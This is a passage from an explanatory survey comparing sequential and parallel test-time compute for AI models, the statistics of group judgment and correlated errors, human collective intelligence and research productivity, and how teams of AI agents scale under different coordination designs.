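Yang and colleagues allowed up to 131,072 tokens for each attempt, 32 times as many, and the advantage of working in sequence largely disappeared. They tested revision on the two models that could take in enough text, having each one criticise and then rewrite its own answer. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with one attempt, 48 after revision, and 52 when it chose among three separate answers. Qwen3-Next solved 31 with one attempt and 30 with either method. The test set upper limits on tokens instead of matching the number each method used, and Flash used nearly twice as many to choose among three answers as it did for revision. The results therefore don't show that separate answers work better than revision for the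 same number of tokens.

A model that keeps rereading its own work can also get stuck. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of building on earlier answers, using three models and three sets of problems. Within four steps, 53.8% of the runs had settled into what they call an attractor, a group of similar answers that the model rarely leaves. This helps if the answers are right, but otherwise the remaining steps are mostly wasted. Long runs by a single model did not consistently solve more problems than 60 independent attempts.

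Switching at random between models during a run helped the run escape, even though two of the three models were much weaker than the best one. On average, these mixed runs reached a right answer at some point on 3.3 percentage points more problems than the same number of separate attempts, but they were more likely to abandon a right answer. Rance and colleagues raised final accuracy by about 2 points on two of the tests by balancing switching early in a run with relying on the best model later.

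Outside feedback gives a long attempt more information to work with. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had models write programs together with proofs that the programs were correct. The proof checker Lean returned error messages after each try and determined whether the final answer was right. The researchers then looked for the point at which further model calls were better used on a new attempt than on continuing the old one.

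For a simple agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model, that point came after only 22 calls. A second system divided the proof into parts, gave each part to its own agent, and kept the finished parts when it changed the program. For this system, continuing a single attempt was better for up to 1,200 calls. So a long attempt keeps its advantage for much longer if it can save partial progress. Even so, in the main test on the same set of problems, the second system solved 46.6% with GPT-5, compared with 53.8% for 16 attempts by the simple agent.

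Together, these experiments suggest that continuing an attempt is worthwhile if it was cut short, receives new information or can build on finished parts. Starting again is better if the model would only reread its own mistakes.

### When more thinking lowers accuracy

More thinking can also make a correct answer wrong. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Yang and colleagues write the change in accuracy as

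(1 − p)r − pd

Revision raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy p is less than r/(r + d), where r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and d is the share of right answers that it spoils. If revision corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 2.5 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% loses 3.5.

The harm can be greater when a model acts instead of just answering. On 160 tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 when it worked straight through, but only 55 when it stopped to review its progress after every two turns. Its actions changed the apps, so it could not simply discard a mistake and start again.

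A single chain of reasoning can also grow too long. Yang and colleagues cite two studies in which one chain, beyond a certain length, did worse than parallel attempts on the same budget. They also cite a study of agents by Kapoor and colleagues, in which raising the reasoning effort gave the same or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and test. Part of the reason may be that once a model has reached the right answer, further checking can't improve it but can lead the model to change it.

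### Passing conclusions between attempts

PaCoRe, short for Parallel Coordinated Reasoning, combines parallel and sequential thinking. A model first makes many separate attempts at a problem, and the system keeps only the conclusion of each. The model then makes a new round of attempts with the problem and all these conclusions as input. After one or more of these rounds, a single final attempt gives the answer.

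Discarding the reasoning keeps the text short enough for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The largest setting makes 32 attempts, then 4, then 1, and uses about 1.8 million tokens on a typical contest problem, although no single attempt is nearly that long. When Hu and colleagues passed on the full reasoning instead of the conclusions, performance got worse as the number of attempts grew.

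The model also had to be trained to use the conclusions. Before this training, it tended to ignore them on programming problems and start from scratch. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, on problems where most of the earlier attempts were wrong, so that copying the majority would usually fail. During training, the model got better at finding the right answer even when every conclusion it read was wrong, which no vote could do.

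They compared the result with GPT-5 on a mathematics contest, programming problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields:

| Model and method | Harvard-MIT contest | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Humanity's Last Exam (text questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting 8-billion-parameter model, one attempt | 75.4% | 70.6% | 9.3% |
| PaCoRe, 4 attempts, then 1 | 88.1% | 75.8% | 13.0% |
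| PaCoRe, 16 attempts, then 1 | 92.9% | 76.7% | 14.6% |
| PaCoRe, 32 attempts, then 4, then 1 | 94.5% | 78.2% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5, one attempt | 93.2% | 83.5% | 26.0% |

In the mathematics contest, PaCoRe with 16 attempts scored 7 points higher than a majority vote of 16 and used about 12% more tokens. Some of that gain comes from PaCoRe's additional training, because the majority vote used the model from before that training. Hu and colleagues also tried running all the attempts one after another, with each reading only the conclusion of the last. For the same number of attempts, a single parallel round followed by a final answer did much better. The attempts form a simple team because they exchange information between rounds, but none has its own role.

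### When a small model can replace a large one

PaCoRe matched GPT-5 in mathematics with a small model, but used about 112 times as many tokens. Since larger models need more computation per token, the two used about the same amount of computation only if GPT-5 uses some 900 billion parameters for each token. OpenAI has not published that figure, so we can't tell which used less.

On Humanity's Last Exam, PaCoRe scored 10 points below GPT-5 despite using about 100 times as many tokens. Many of the questions depend on specialised knowledge, and a model can't use reasoning to recover facts it never learned. Yang and colleagues summarise earlier work, by Snell and colleagues among others, as showing that a small model with more test-time compute can match a much larger one on problems it already solves some of the time. The formula for repeated attempts shows why that condition matters. If a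 small model needs a tenth of the compute per attempt, it can make ten attempts for every one by the large model. Its chance of succeeding at least once is then 65% if each attempt has a 10% chance, but under 10% if each has a 1% chance.

The large model also has an advantage when the test is imperfect. If a test accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, 67% of the accepted answers are right for a model that is right 2% of the time, compared with 99% for a model that is right half the time.

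Yang and colleagues compared their inexpensive models with a single attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In mathematics, Opus solved 57 of the 60 problems at an average of $0.103 each. The best inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash choosing among three answers, solved 52 at an average of $0.176 each at peak prices. Off-peak prices were about half as high, which made it slightly cheaper than Opus. On the app tasks, Opus completed 148 of 160 and the best inexpensive configuration completed 82. In programming, Flash solved 99 of 100 problems with a single attempt at less than half the price of Opus, so extra attempts were unnecessary. Opus solved 93, or 99 once the researchers supplied a missing software library.

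### Why repeated attempts favour small models trained for longer

Developers can also choose a model's size with repeated attempts in mind. Hoffmann's rule recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Near that size, making the model a little smaller and training it on more text barely reduces its accuracy. But every reduction in size lowers the compute needed for each attempt, so the same budget allows more attempts. If the model will make many attempts at each question, the best size must therefore be smaller than the rule suggests.

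Roberts and colleagues make this precise by adding a term for the number of attempts, k, to Hoffmann's formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. G and γ describe how much repeated attempts help, and L now measures errors on a task after k attempts. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, so a budget of C operations per position in the answer allows k = C/(2N) attempts. The last term then grows with N, so the best model size is smaller.

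They tested this with 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. In one comparison, every model had the same training budget and the same budget for answering. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best model near Hoffmann's ratio had 455 million parameters. Its answering budget allowed about two attempts, and it got 27.3% right. A model with 37 million parameters, trained on about twelve times as much text, could make 27 attempts on the same budget and got 49.9% right. Small models trained for longer did better on all eight tasks, and still did better on the three tasks where the researchers trained the models further on examples of the task.

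Developers already train small models for longer to cut running costs. Google trained the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens, or nearly 900 per parameter. The new result gives them another reason, but so far it comes from simple tasks and very small models. A question also counted as solved if any attempt was right, so the advantage would shrink wherever nobody can reliably pick out the right answer. Measuring compute only in arithmetic operations may also favour small models. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which accounting for the movement of data in and out of memory removed much of small models' apparent advantage when they made many attempts or reasoned at length.

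## How well groups of people combine their thinking

Several attempts by one AI model tend to miss the same things. People differ more in what they know and in the mistakes they make, so a group may gain more from adding people than a model gains from adding attempts. But people also have to explain their ideas to each other and agree on what to do, which takes more effort as the group grows.

### Why numbers help

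Groups benefit partly because their members' independent errors tend to cancel. If several people estimate a distance and each is as likely to guess too high as too low, the average will usually be closer to the true distance than a single guess. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the average of sixteen guesses is typically off by a quarter as much as a single guess.

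People also know different things. In 1989 Michaelsen and colleagues gave students a course test, first alone and then in groups, and 215 of 222 groups scored higher than their best member had alone. A group can do this just by pooling what its members already know. If one student knows the answer to question 3 and another knows the answer to question 8, the group can answer both, provided the others can tell who is right.

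The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how a majority vote becomes more accurate as more people vote. His jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them right. It assumes that every juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that the jurors' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

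Suppose each juror is right 60% of the time. In a jury of three, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. In a jury of five, the majority is right 68% of the time, and in a jury of 101, about 98%. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, adding jurors makes the verdict less likely to be right, and the majority in a jury of three is right 35% of the time.

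### How shared errors limit a crowd

A secret ballot doesn't make votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that jurors who never influence each other can still make the same mistake, because they hear the same witnesses, share a language and methods of reasoning, and sit in the same noisy or overheated room.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of people has the same correlation between their errors, the formula is

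effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

where n is the number of people. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they all make the same error.

The formula follows from dividing each person's error into a shared part and a private part. With a correlation of 0.2, the shared part makes up 20% of the variance, which is the average squared error. Averaging sixteen estimates leaves the shared 20% unchanged and divides the private 80% by sixteen, reducing it to 5%. The total is 25% of one person's variance, the same as for four independent people. Even an infinite crowd could not get below 20%, so no crowd with this correlation can be more accurate than five independent people.

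| Correlation between errors | 4 people count as | 16 people count as | 1,000 people count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Experts often agree closely. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly sales of advertising pages, using the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which makes thirteen people equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between doctors, and higher ones in economics and sports forecasting. But forecasts can be correlated without their errors being correlated, since good forecasters also agree because they are right. Applying the formula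 to forecasts instead of errors may therefore understate the value of a panel.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring errors directly, although its judges were AI models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

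Because shared errors matter so much, a weaker expert who thinks differently can improve a panel more than a stronger one who thinks like the rest. Broomell and Budescu give a formula from Hogarth (1978), in which the correlation between a panel's average forecast and the truth equals a typical member's correlation with the truth multiplied by the square root of the effective number. If four experts' forecasts each correlate 0.50 with the truth and 0.6 with one another, their average correlates 0.60 with the truth. If four weaker experts' forecasts each correlate 0.45 with the truth but only 0.3 with one another, their average correlates 0.65 with the truth.

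A larger crowd can do worse than a smaller one when some questions mislead most people. Suppose the evidence points the wrong way in 40% of cases, and each juror has a 45% chance of being right in those cases and an 80% chance in the rest. A single juror is then right 66% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven jurors is right 74% of the time. A majority vote of about a thousand is right only 60% of the time, because it gets nearly every easy case right and nearly every misleading case wrong. *When the crowd gets it wrong* (2025) found the same pattern in simulations, where groups of certain sizes did better than infinitely large ones.

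### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated chess player, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. Microsoft hosted the game, at a pace of one move a day. Four young players, aged 14 to 19, recommended moves for the World Team, visitors discussed them on a public forum, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. According to Michael Nielsen's essay *Kasparov versus the World*, more than 5,000 people voted on a typical move and about 50,000 voted at least once. On one move, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves.

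The World Team played far better than its average member, and Nielsen argues that it played better than any of its members could have alone. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Later computer analysis showed that the team could still have drawn at move 54.

Voting alone doesn't explain this, since Anatoly Karpov, another former world champion, had easily beaten a voting crowd in 1996. Nielsen gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the four advisers. She collected the best ideas from the forum and from strong players who wrote to her, and published them as a tree of possible moves and replies. People could see which lines others had already refuted, so they didn't have to examine them again. The team followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

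A commenter on Nielsen's essay says that voting filters out bad moves surprisingly well. A typical position allows about thirty moves, so uninformed votes scatter across them while informed votes concentrate on two or three. The commenter also thinks the crowd's size had little to do with the result, and that Kasparov was really playing Krush and a few grandmasters. Nielsen replies that many people made small contributions, which reached the board through Krush.

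Relying on one coordinator also made the voters' errors more alike. At move 54, the other three advisers recommended moves that would have held the draw. The team followed Krush and the forum instead and played a move that lost by force.

Yudkowsky saw the game as evidence that human thinking combines poorly. Five thousand brains together have about 10^18 synapses and Kasparov's has about 10^14, yet Kasparov won. Yudkowsky acknowledged that many of the voters were too weak to contribute much, but argued that this is typical of human groups, because nobody can copy a master's skill into other people's heads. A voter who understood part of a position could only explain it in words, and each reader had to work it out again.

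Yudkowsky later added a correction saying that Kasparov had been reading the World Team's forum during the game, so he could see their plans while they could not see his. Yudkowsky accepts that this weakens the evidence substantially. Kasparov also consulted two other players and used chess programs, and the World Team used programs too, so the game did not pit one unaided brain against five thousand.

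The result still counts against the idea that thinking power simply adds up across brains, since a ten-thousandfold advantage should have been enough to win even with someone spying on the forum. But few people hold that idea, and one close game can't show how quickly the gains from extra people shrink. The comparison with Karpov's game suggests that organisation matters a great deal, although two games with different players are weak evidence.

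### Experiments on small groups

The best-known experiment on group size tested physical strength rather than thinking. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how hard people pulled on a rope and published the results in 1913. One person pulling alone averaged 63 kg of force. Three people together pulled 160 kg, or 53 kg each, and eight pulled 248 kg, or 31 kg each, so eight people pulled only about four times as hard as one. The fall in output per person as a group grows is now called the Ringelmann effect, and researchers have since looked for it in teams of AI agents. For decades, psychologists cited the result from a 1927 account by another author, until Kravitz and Martin found the original report and described it in *Ringelmann rediscovered* (1986).

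Ingham and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of up to six in *The Ringelmann effect* (1974). Output per person fell when a second and a third person joined, but hardly fell after that. Some of the loss could come from people pulling at slightly different moments. To test whether people also tried less hard, researchers had some participants pull alone while believing that others were pulling with them. These participants pulled less hard than people who knew they were alone, according to FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, so part of the loss comes from lower motivation.

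Thinking in groups creates problems that pulling a rope together does not, such as waiting to speak and deciding whose idea to use. Some groups handle these problems better than others. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five on tasks including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation (*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, 2010). Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for over 40% of the variation in scores, much as general intelligence does for individuals.

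This group factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence or to that of the most intelligent member. It was more closely related to how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes, and to how evenly they shared the conversation. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the emotion-reading test.

Other researchers have challenged both the factor and its proposed causes. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the predicted effect. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from several studies and argued that the evidence for a general factor was weak, partly because a few groups that made little effort on any task could create the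 appearance of one.

Woolley and several colleagues answered in 2021 with a much larger analysis, *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, led by Christoph Riedl. They combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups in total, again found a general factor, and concluded that how a group works together predicts its ability better than its members' individual skill does. The evidence that some general factor exists now looks fairly strong, but researchers still dispute how much of it comes from individual intelligence. The groups were small and usually worked together for a few hours, so the results are weak evidence about a laboratory of five hundred people.

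### More researchers for the same progress

Research as a whole gives a much longer record of what extra people add. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares rates of progress with the number of researchers involved, which it estimates by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The density of transistors on computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of the period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

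"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also found falling research productivity in crop yields and medicine. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had, if anything, slowed. Progress per researcher had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion in 2013 without such figures. He argued that science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, because the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the later period had far more scientists. He admits that he was judging most fields from a great distance.

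One explanation is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and later ones require more knowledge, more precise equipment and more attempts. Another is that researchers duplicate each other's work. If ten laboratories pursue the same promising idea, nine of them may add little, even if the idea is easy.

These explanations are difficult to separate using the chip figures. If 18 times as many researchers do 18 times as much useful work, each doubling has become 18 times as hard, but if duplication means they do only six times as much, each doubling has become six times as hard. Progress would be equally steady in either case. Duplication could be the whole explanation only if the additional researchers contributed nothing, which is hard to believe, but any mixture of the two explanations fits the figures.

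More years of data don't help much, because researcher numbers and accumulated knowledge have risen together. A better test would be a sudden change in the number of researchers while knowledge stayed the same, for example after an unexpected doubling of a field's budget. Even then, the recruits might be less able than the existing staff, and their results could take years to appear. Counting duplicate discoveries would miss most duplicated work, because laboratories seldom publish their failures.

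Yudkowsky also objects that if problems were simply getting harder, progress would stay steady only if fields added scientists at just the rate needed to offset the growing difficulty. A company like Intel might plan its hiring that way, he writes, but no one coordinates science as a whole. Growth theory explains how progress could stay steady without coordination. If the number of researchers grows steadily and problems get harder as knowledge accumulates, a field that speeds up reaches the harder problems sooner and slows down again, so progress settles at a steady rate.

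Growth models usually represent duplicated research with a parallelisation penalty, which is an exponent below one on the number of researchers. The historical record fits many combinations of this penalty and research getting harder over time, so it isn't enough to determine how much a sudden large increase in research effort would achieve.

### Which losses are specific to people

Yudkowsky credits Hanson with asking why an obstacle that holds people back wouldn't hold back AIs as well. Some obstacles clearly come from human biology. People can pass on what they understand only through speech, writing and demonstration, which are slow and lose much of the detail. Every new scientist spends many years learning what others already know, and then works for only part of each day.

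Other losses come from careers and institutions. Yudkowsky cites the physicist Max Planck's remark that new theories win when their opponents die. If so, progress would have to wait for a generation to retire, however many scientists there were. Yudkowsky also suggests that an organisation has room for only one to five "heroes", and that other people stop attempting important work once those places seem taken. This might explain why a company of ten people can seem as innovative as one of ten thousand, but he does not find the idea especially convincing and offers no data for it.

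Some obstacles come from the problems themselves. A discovery that depends on an earlier one has to wait for it, whoever does the research. If ideas are getting harder to find, they are harder for any kind of mind, though perhaps not equally. Yudkowsky accepts that if these obstacles were the main reason progress is slow, AIs that spread onto more hardware would gain little more from their numbers than human scientists do. He thinks the human causes matter more, but describes this as a guess outside his field.

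Shared errors belong partly to each group. Some come from common schooling and fashion, and others from evidence that would mislead anyone. Copying an expert would remove the need for schooling but make shared errors worse. Sixteen copies of the best researcher in a field could divide up a large experiment very well, but their combined judgment of whether it was worth doing might be little better than that of one copy.

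## How teams of AI agents scale

Like a human team, a team of AI agents has to divide the work, share what its members find and catch their mistakes, although the agents don't need schooling or sleep.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the task, chooses an action such as searching the web or running a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. A lone agent keeps everything it has seen in one running text. In a team, each agent has its own text and learns about the others' work through messages, which are usually much shorter than the work they describe. A team can explore more at once, but no agent sees everything the team has seen.

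### Four team designs

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, each agent attempts the task alone, and a final step joins their outputs. In a centralised team, an agent called the orchestrator divides the task among the other agents, checks and merges their results, and may then hand out more work. A decentralised team has no leader. Its agents send their findings to all the others, debate them for several rounds and settle on an answer together. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents exchange some messages directly.

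The independent team is weaker than the repeated attempts discussed earlier, because nobody votes on the outputs or picks the best one.

Teams whose members communicate take many more turns (steps of reasoning and response) than single agents or independent teams. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, an independent team 11.4, a decentralised team 26.1, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3.

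### One agent or several on the same budget

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations. They combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the five designs on four benchmarks, and eight of those models with the same designs on two more. Every design had the same tools and instructions. To match the computation, they let a single agent reason for more rounds than each member of a team. The table shows how often a single agent succeeded, and how much higher or lower the success rate was for two of the team designs:

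| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain in finance means centralised teams completed 63.1% of the tasks. Decentralised teams did best on web research (a 9.2% gain) and workplace tasks (a 5.6% gain). Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

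The financial tasks are easy to divide. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and covered less material.

The planning tasks involve crafting objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the third job was necessary. The team then used much of its budget on messages. Every team design did worse than a single agent on these tasks, and even the best, the hybrid team, did 39.1% worse.

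Kim and colleagues matched reasoning budgets, but their efficiency figures imply that teams used more tokens in total. A single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as a centralised team, and their average success rates were almost equal, so the centralised team must have used about three times as many tokens. Part of its gain in finance may therefore come from extra computation.

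Other comparisons with matched budgets also favour single agents. *PACE* (2026) discusses an experiment by Tran and Kiela on questions that require combining several facts. With only 100 thinking tokens, debating agents scored 7.7 percentage points higher than a single agent, but both were cut off before they finished reasoning. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single agent led by 2.3 to 3.5 points. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of a planner, an executor and a critic tied with a single agent, even when the team had two to three times as much compute.

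### When one agent already does well

In the model Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, extra agents help less as a single agent's success rate rises, and stop helping at about 45%. This threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of AI model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. One reason is that a team can add little to an agent that already succeeds most of the time, but coordinating the team takes just as much work.

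The evidence for the threshold is weaker than that success rate suggests. With only six benchmarks, it's hard to separate the effect of single-agent success from that of other task features. In Minecraft planning, for example, single agents score above the threshold, but the steps also have to be done in order. When the researchers accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark, single-agent success still predicted performance, but the evidence that it reduces the benefit of extra agents was no longer conclusive. The journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle.

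The threshold also doesn't imply that teams will become useless as models improve. Better models will score above 45% on more of the existing tasks, but people can then give them harder ones.

### How errors spread

If nobody checks an agent's work, its mistakes go straight into the final answer. From records of agents' work, Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised teams, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 in centralised teams, where the orchestrator checks each result. These factors measure how much extra work came from failures of coordination. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose much less, by 10% to 30%.

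Central checking was most useful for catching omissions. Independent teams failed to use a fact they had already established in 24.1% of cases, and centralised teams in 8.3%. But more elaborate coordination creates new kinds of failure. Agents misunderstood messages or clashed over who was doing what in 1.8% of cases for centralised teams and 12.4% for hybrid teams.

The fitted model accounts for only about 37% of the variation in success rates in held-out results. A simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full model is better at picking the best design than at predicting success rates. It picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those cases were the same kinds of task it was fitted to, and it predicted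 success rates poorly on a new kind of task.

Most of these teams were small, but a separate test used up to nine agents. One of Google's weaker models did best with seven, while a centralised team running a stronger model gained little beyond five. Total turns rose with roughly the 1.7 power of team size, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. On a fixed budget, adding agents therefore soon leaves each one with little capacity to reason.

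### How many agents a team is worth

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many independent agents a team is equivalent to. They start from the effective-number formula used for groups of people, but let the correlation between agents change with the size of the team. If the correlation in a team of N agents is c × N^(−β), then

effective size = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

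The coefficient c sets how similar the agents' answers are, and the exponent β sets how quickly that similarity falls as the number of agents, N, increases. If β is zero, the team's effective size can never exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, roughly as N^β/c. It grows in proportion to N only if β is at least 1.

Debate tends to push β towards zero. Suppose an agent with a minority answer has a fixed probability, q, of switching to the most common answer each time it sees another agent give it. If it sees k other agents in each of t rounds, about (1 − q)^(kt) of the initial disagreement remains. With a 10% chance of switching, four other agents and three rounds, 28% remains. This fraction doesn't depend on the size of the team, so adding agents doesn't make their answers any less alike.

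Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 agents, mostly running a 7-billion-parameter model. Some teams debated. In others, each agent saw only its own earlier answer and could correct it. Their fitted values give these effective sizes:

| Team | 3 agents count as | 30 agents count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on multiple-choice questions, one model | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Debate on multiple-choice questions, three models | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
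| Debate on arithmetic problems, one model | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Debate on arithmetic problems, three models | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Self-correction on arithmetic problems, one model | 2.0 | 5.8 | None |

Values fitted to teams of up to five agents predicted the effective size of larger teams with an average error of 5% to 12%, depending on the model. A developer could therefore test a small team before paying for a large one.

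These figures measure how varied the answers are, so, as with expert forecasts, they can undervalue agents that agree because they are right. But the accuracy results also gave little reason to prefer debate to self-correction. On the arithmetic problems, where accuracy started at about 10%, self-correction raised it by 18.2 percentage points and debate by 16.4. Seeing answers to unrelated problems affected the variety of the agents' answers in much the same way as self-correction did. The benefit seems to come from reconsidering the problem, which an agent can do alone.

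The experiments also gave every agent the same short question and the same role, so there was no work to divide. The law describes how well a panel combines its judgments, and we can infer much less from it about a team whose members investigate different things.

### Mixing different models

Using different models makes agents' answers less alike. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of questions, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen identical agents reached 65.3% accuracy by majority vote. Two agents with different models and different personas, such as a mathematician and a logician, reached 67.7%. Beating the sixteen took four agents with different models alone, or eight with different personas alone. Teams of identical agents stopped improving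 at about four members, and mixed teams at about eight.

Part of this advantage may come from how the comparison works. The score for identical agents is an average over the three models, including the weakest, while a mixed team can benefit from including the strongest.

Mixing models that differ too much in ability can also make a team perform worse. An agent with a different point of view helps only if it is good enough to be right where the others are wrong. In Kim and colleagues' tests on web research, mixed centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed decentralised teams scored 2 points higher.

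### A shared library instead of a meeting

Many team designs deliver every agent's work to all the others or to one orchestrator, so the agents or the orchestrator must read more as the team grows. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system designed to remove this limit. Its agents publish short reports of finished work in a shared library, citing the reports they built on. They have no roles and never write to each other directly. Agents search the library when they need something and get back a limited number of reports, so the amount each agent reads doesn't grow with the team. The search ranks reports by relevance and by how often later reports cite them, much as a web search engine uses links between pages.

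With a 9-billion-parameter model, going from one agent to sixteen raised the success rate from 38.1% to 65.3% on web research, from 24% to 56% on writing formal proofs, and from 4.1% to 29.4% on finding contradictions in software manuals. On software repair, performance levelled off after eight agents. It levelled off at the same point when the agents never communicated, which suggests that the model could not solve the remaining problems however the team was organised.

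To separate the benefit of communication from that of having more agents, Qi and colleagues compared three versions of a four-agent team:

| Four agents with | Web research | Formal proofs | Software repair | Finding contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared library | 55.1% | 42.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| Private notes only | 46.8% | 38.0% | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| No library | 38.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 8.1% |

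Reading each other's reports accounts for about half or more of the gain over agents with no library. Removing citations from the ranking of reports lowered the success rate of eight agents on web research from 60.0% to 40.8%.

The older designs scaled much worse. On web research, a debating team used almost nine times as many tokens with sixteen agents as with two, but its accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%. ScaleMAS kept improving at finding contradictions as it grew to 128 agents, reaching 50.9%. On formal proofs, it had made most of its gains by sixteen agents.

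These results show that some of the limits in earlier experiments came from the method of coordination, but not that a team beats one agent given the same amount of computation, because sixteen agents used far more computation than one. On web research, eight agents took about 5.4 times as many turns in total as a single agent, and nobody tested a single agent with that many turns.

### Several small teams

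If a program can score every result, a developer can also run several teams and keep the best result. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using 100 agents, each running a 27-billion-parameter model for 12 hours. Ten separate teams of ten did better than 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks, which included writing fast code, designing structures and formalising mathematics. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on the four tasks where the researchers tested one. On each of those tasks, a single team of 100 did worse than a single team of 64.

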